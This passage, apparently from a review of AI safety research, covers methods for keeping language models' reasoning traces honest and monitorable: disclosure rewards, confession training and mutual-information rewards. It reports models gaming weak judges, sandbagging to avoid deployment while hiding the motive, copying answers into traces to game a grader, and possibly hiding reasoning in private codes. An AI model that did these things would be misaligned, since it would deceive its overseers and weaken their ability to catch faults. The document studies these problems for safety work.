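The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter model whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. A monitor read part of each trace and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and harmful answers) rose from 64% to 75% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and by about 5 points on two similar sets. One reason is that the trained model less often wrote a plan to help with a harmful request without carrying it out. Its traces also became slightly shorter, so extra length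 can't explain the gain.

There is less evidence that answers came to depend more on undamaged traces. On a set of ethical questions, the share of traces containing a passage that measurably affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, which is well within the margin of error.

### Rewarding agreement between a monitor and a verifier

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a more specific reward, which the model gets for admitting that a particular part of the prompt influenced its answer. They built pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an addition such as a suggested answer, a medical finding or an incentive to lie. For each addition they defined a target behaviour, such as telling the lie.

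A large Qwen model judges each attempt in two separate calls. In one it acts as a verifier, reading the answer without the trace and deciding whether it shows the target behaviour. In the other it acts as a monitor, reading the trace without the answer. It then decides whether the trace openly gives the addition as a reason and commits to the behaviour. The two verdicts determine the reward:

| Target behaviour in the answer | Disclosed in the trace | Reward |
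|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

The penalties discourage the model from hiding an influence and from announcing behaviour it doesn't carry out. But a model that lies and explains its incentive earns 4 points, while one that ignores the incentive and tells the truth earns nothing. Training on this reward changes the model's answers as well as its traces, so it could make the model more willing to lie. This wouldn't show up in a monitorability score, which doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. A developer would probably need to add a reward for good conduct.

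Fu and colleagues trained three open models of 4 to 24 billion parameters and tested each with three monitors. The average score rose for all nine pairs of model and monitor, but by very different amounts. With gpt-oss-120b as the monitor, it rose from 46 to 76 out of 100 for Mistral Small and from 73.5 to 74.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. Scores on some tasks fell considerably. Two other methods, in which each model learned from a copy of itself given extra guidance about disclosure, also generally improved the averages.

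The researchers also calculated a stricter score, which assumes the worst case about which answers the monitor flags. In the earlier example, a hint accounts for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, and a monitor that flags any 60 of them gets a perfect original score. But 25 of those flags might be on answers the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 35 of the 60 answers that the hint caused, or 58%. Mistral Small's stricter score still rose from 37 to 62. The models were never asked to evade a monitor in these tests, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last if they tried.

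### Confessions

A model can also disclose its misbehaviour outside the trace. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model answers as usual and then, when prompted by a system message, writes a report called a confession. In it, the model lists its explicit and implicit instructions, assesses whether its answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

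A judge model reads the task, the answer and the confession, but not the trace. It scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and can get more by admitting the cheating in its confession.

If c is the confession and H is its honesty score, the update points along

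R(y) × ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) ) + H × ∇ log π(c | x, z, y)

H multiplies only the gradient of the confession's tokens, so nobody has to score the trace. Training could still change the trace through the shared weights. Using a separate model for the confession, as the mind-and-face method does for the output, would prevent this but could make confessions less accurate. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may confess better about its own work than a separate model would, because it can draw on internal computation it never wrote down.

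OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed therefore depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. Most of the missed cases seem to have been honest confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake.

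OpenAI also tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and a weak judge that counted badly scored both the answer and the confession. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted this. Yet the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

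Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the model's chances of being rewarded. Suppose an honest solution to a hard task passes 10% of the time and a hack passes 50% of the time, so hacking earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed 50% of the time. But the model can easily show the judge how it hacked, and if the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, admitting the hack earns more reward than denying it.

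Confessions don't fully replace trace monitoring. In many of Guan and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the trace, although it did better in some. This is partly because many of those tests check whether a hint influenced the model, while a confession reports broken instructions. A trace can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no trace at all, so they might remain useful if traces stop being readable.

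### What disclosure training can miss

A trace can predict an output perfectly without revealing the motive behind it. In the database example, the conditional model may avoid the password because the job looks like a test. A trace that states this reason earns no more mutual-information reward than one that omits it, if both predict the model's actions equally well. Anwar and colleagues assume that the monitor is looking for a property of the output, and say it is unclear whether their analysis covers properties of the model, such as its awareness of its situation.

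Even a property of the output can stay hidden. If a is the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats, the mutual information splits into two parts:

I(y; z | x) = I(a; z | x) + I(y; z | a, x)

The first part is what the trace reveals about cheating, and the second is everything else it reveals about the output. A trace that always gives the program's variable names but never mentions cheating raises only the second part. Anwar and colleagues therefore say that a positive total is necessary but not sufficient for the trace to help a monitor. They expect the total to be a useful target because adding information about the output can't make any of the output's properties harder to predict, as long as training doesn't remove other information.

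Confessions can leave out motives too. After Barak and colleagues trained a model to confess, it did worse on a test of sandbagging, in which scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of these borderline failures, it admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. Fu and colleagues' reward requires the model to state a reason, but only for influences that the researchers put into the prompt.

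A model might also learn to raise mutual information without disclosing anything useful, most obviously by copying the answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues encouraged this by training gpt-oss-120b with two prompts that described the grader. In one, they told the model that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. In the other, they explained the formula and how to exploit it.

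| Prompt | Estimated mutual information | Traces with at least two copies of the answer | Traces with explicit gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Says that predictability earns reward | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Explains the formula and its weaknesses | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |

The researchers consider the gaming rare and its effect on the measure small. They point out that copying doesn't help when other traces in the group already predict the same answer. But the jump from 4% to 55% shows that the model changed its traces in response to what it knew about the grader, even if it gained little. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that in the later experiments, deleting copied answers from the traces hardly changed the results, so copying doesn't explain the gains.

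Private codes are harder to rule out, because the limit on outputs discourages them but doesn't make them impossible. If one did develop, Anwar and colleagues suggest using the model as its own monitor, because it can interpret its own code. The developer would then not have to decode it, but would still need the model to give an honest verdict.

The argument that confessing is the easiest way to earn reward depends on the judge understanding what the model admits. A reader of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues expected the method to work for blatant hacks but not for faults that people would struggle to notice, because checking a claim that nothing went wrong is then as hard as checking the original work. Suppose the judge catches 1% of confessions that omit a subtle fault, but misunderstands and rejects 5% of those that describe it. If the two kinds of confession otherwise score the same,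 omitting the fault earns more reward.

Training the trace also makes it weaker evidence about faults in the rest of training. An untrained trace can reveal a broken grader or an unexpected goal partly because nobody has taught the model what its trace should look like. After mutual-information training, replacement may also have removed the behaviour that would have led the developer to the fault. *Monitorability Is Trainable* replies that the method avoids training against a monitor. Judge models from three companies all rated the repaired traces better, so the gain wasn't specific to one judge. But the paper warns that good scores could create misplaced confidence, and it leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion.

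If disclosure training is a separate stage, the developer loses less of this evidence, because they can keep a copy of the model from before that stage and examine its traces. With confessions, the developer can train the model's report and use the unscored trace to check whether the report is true.
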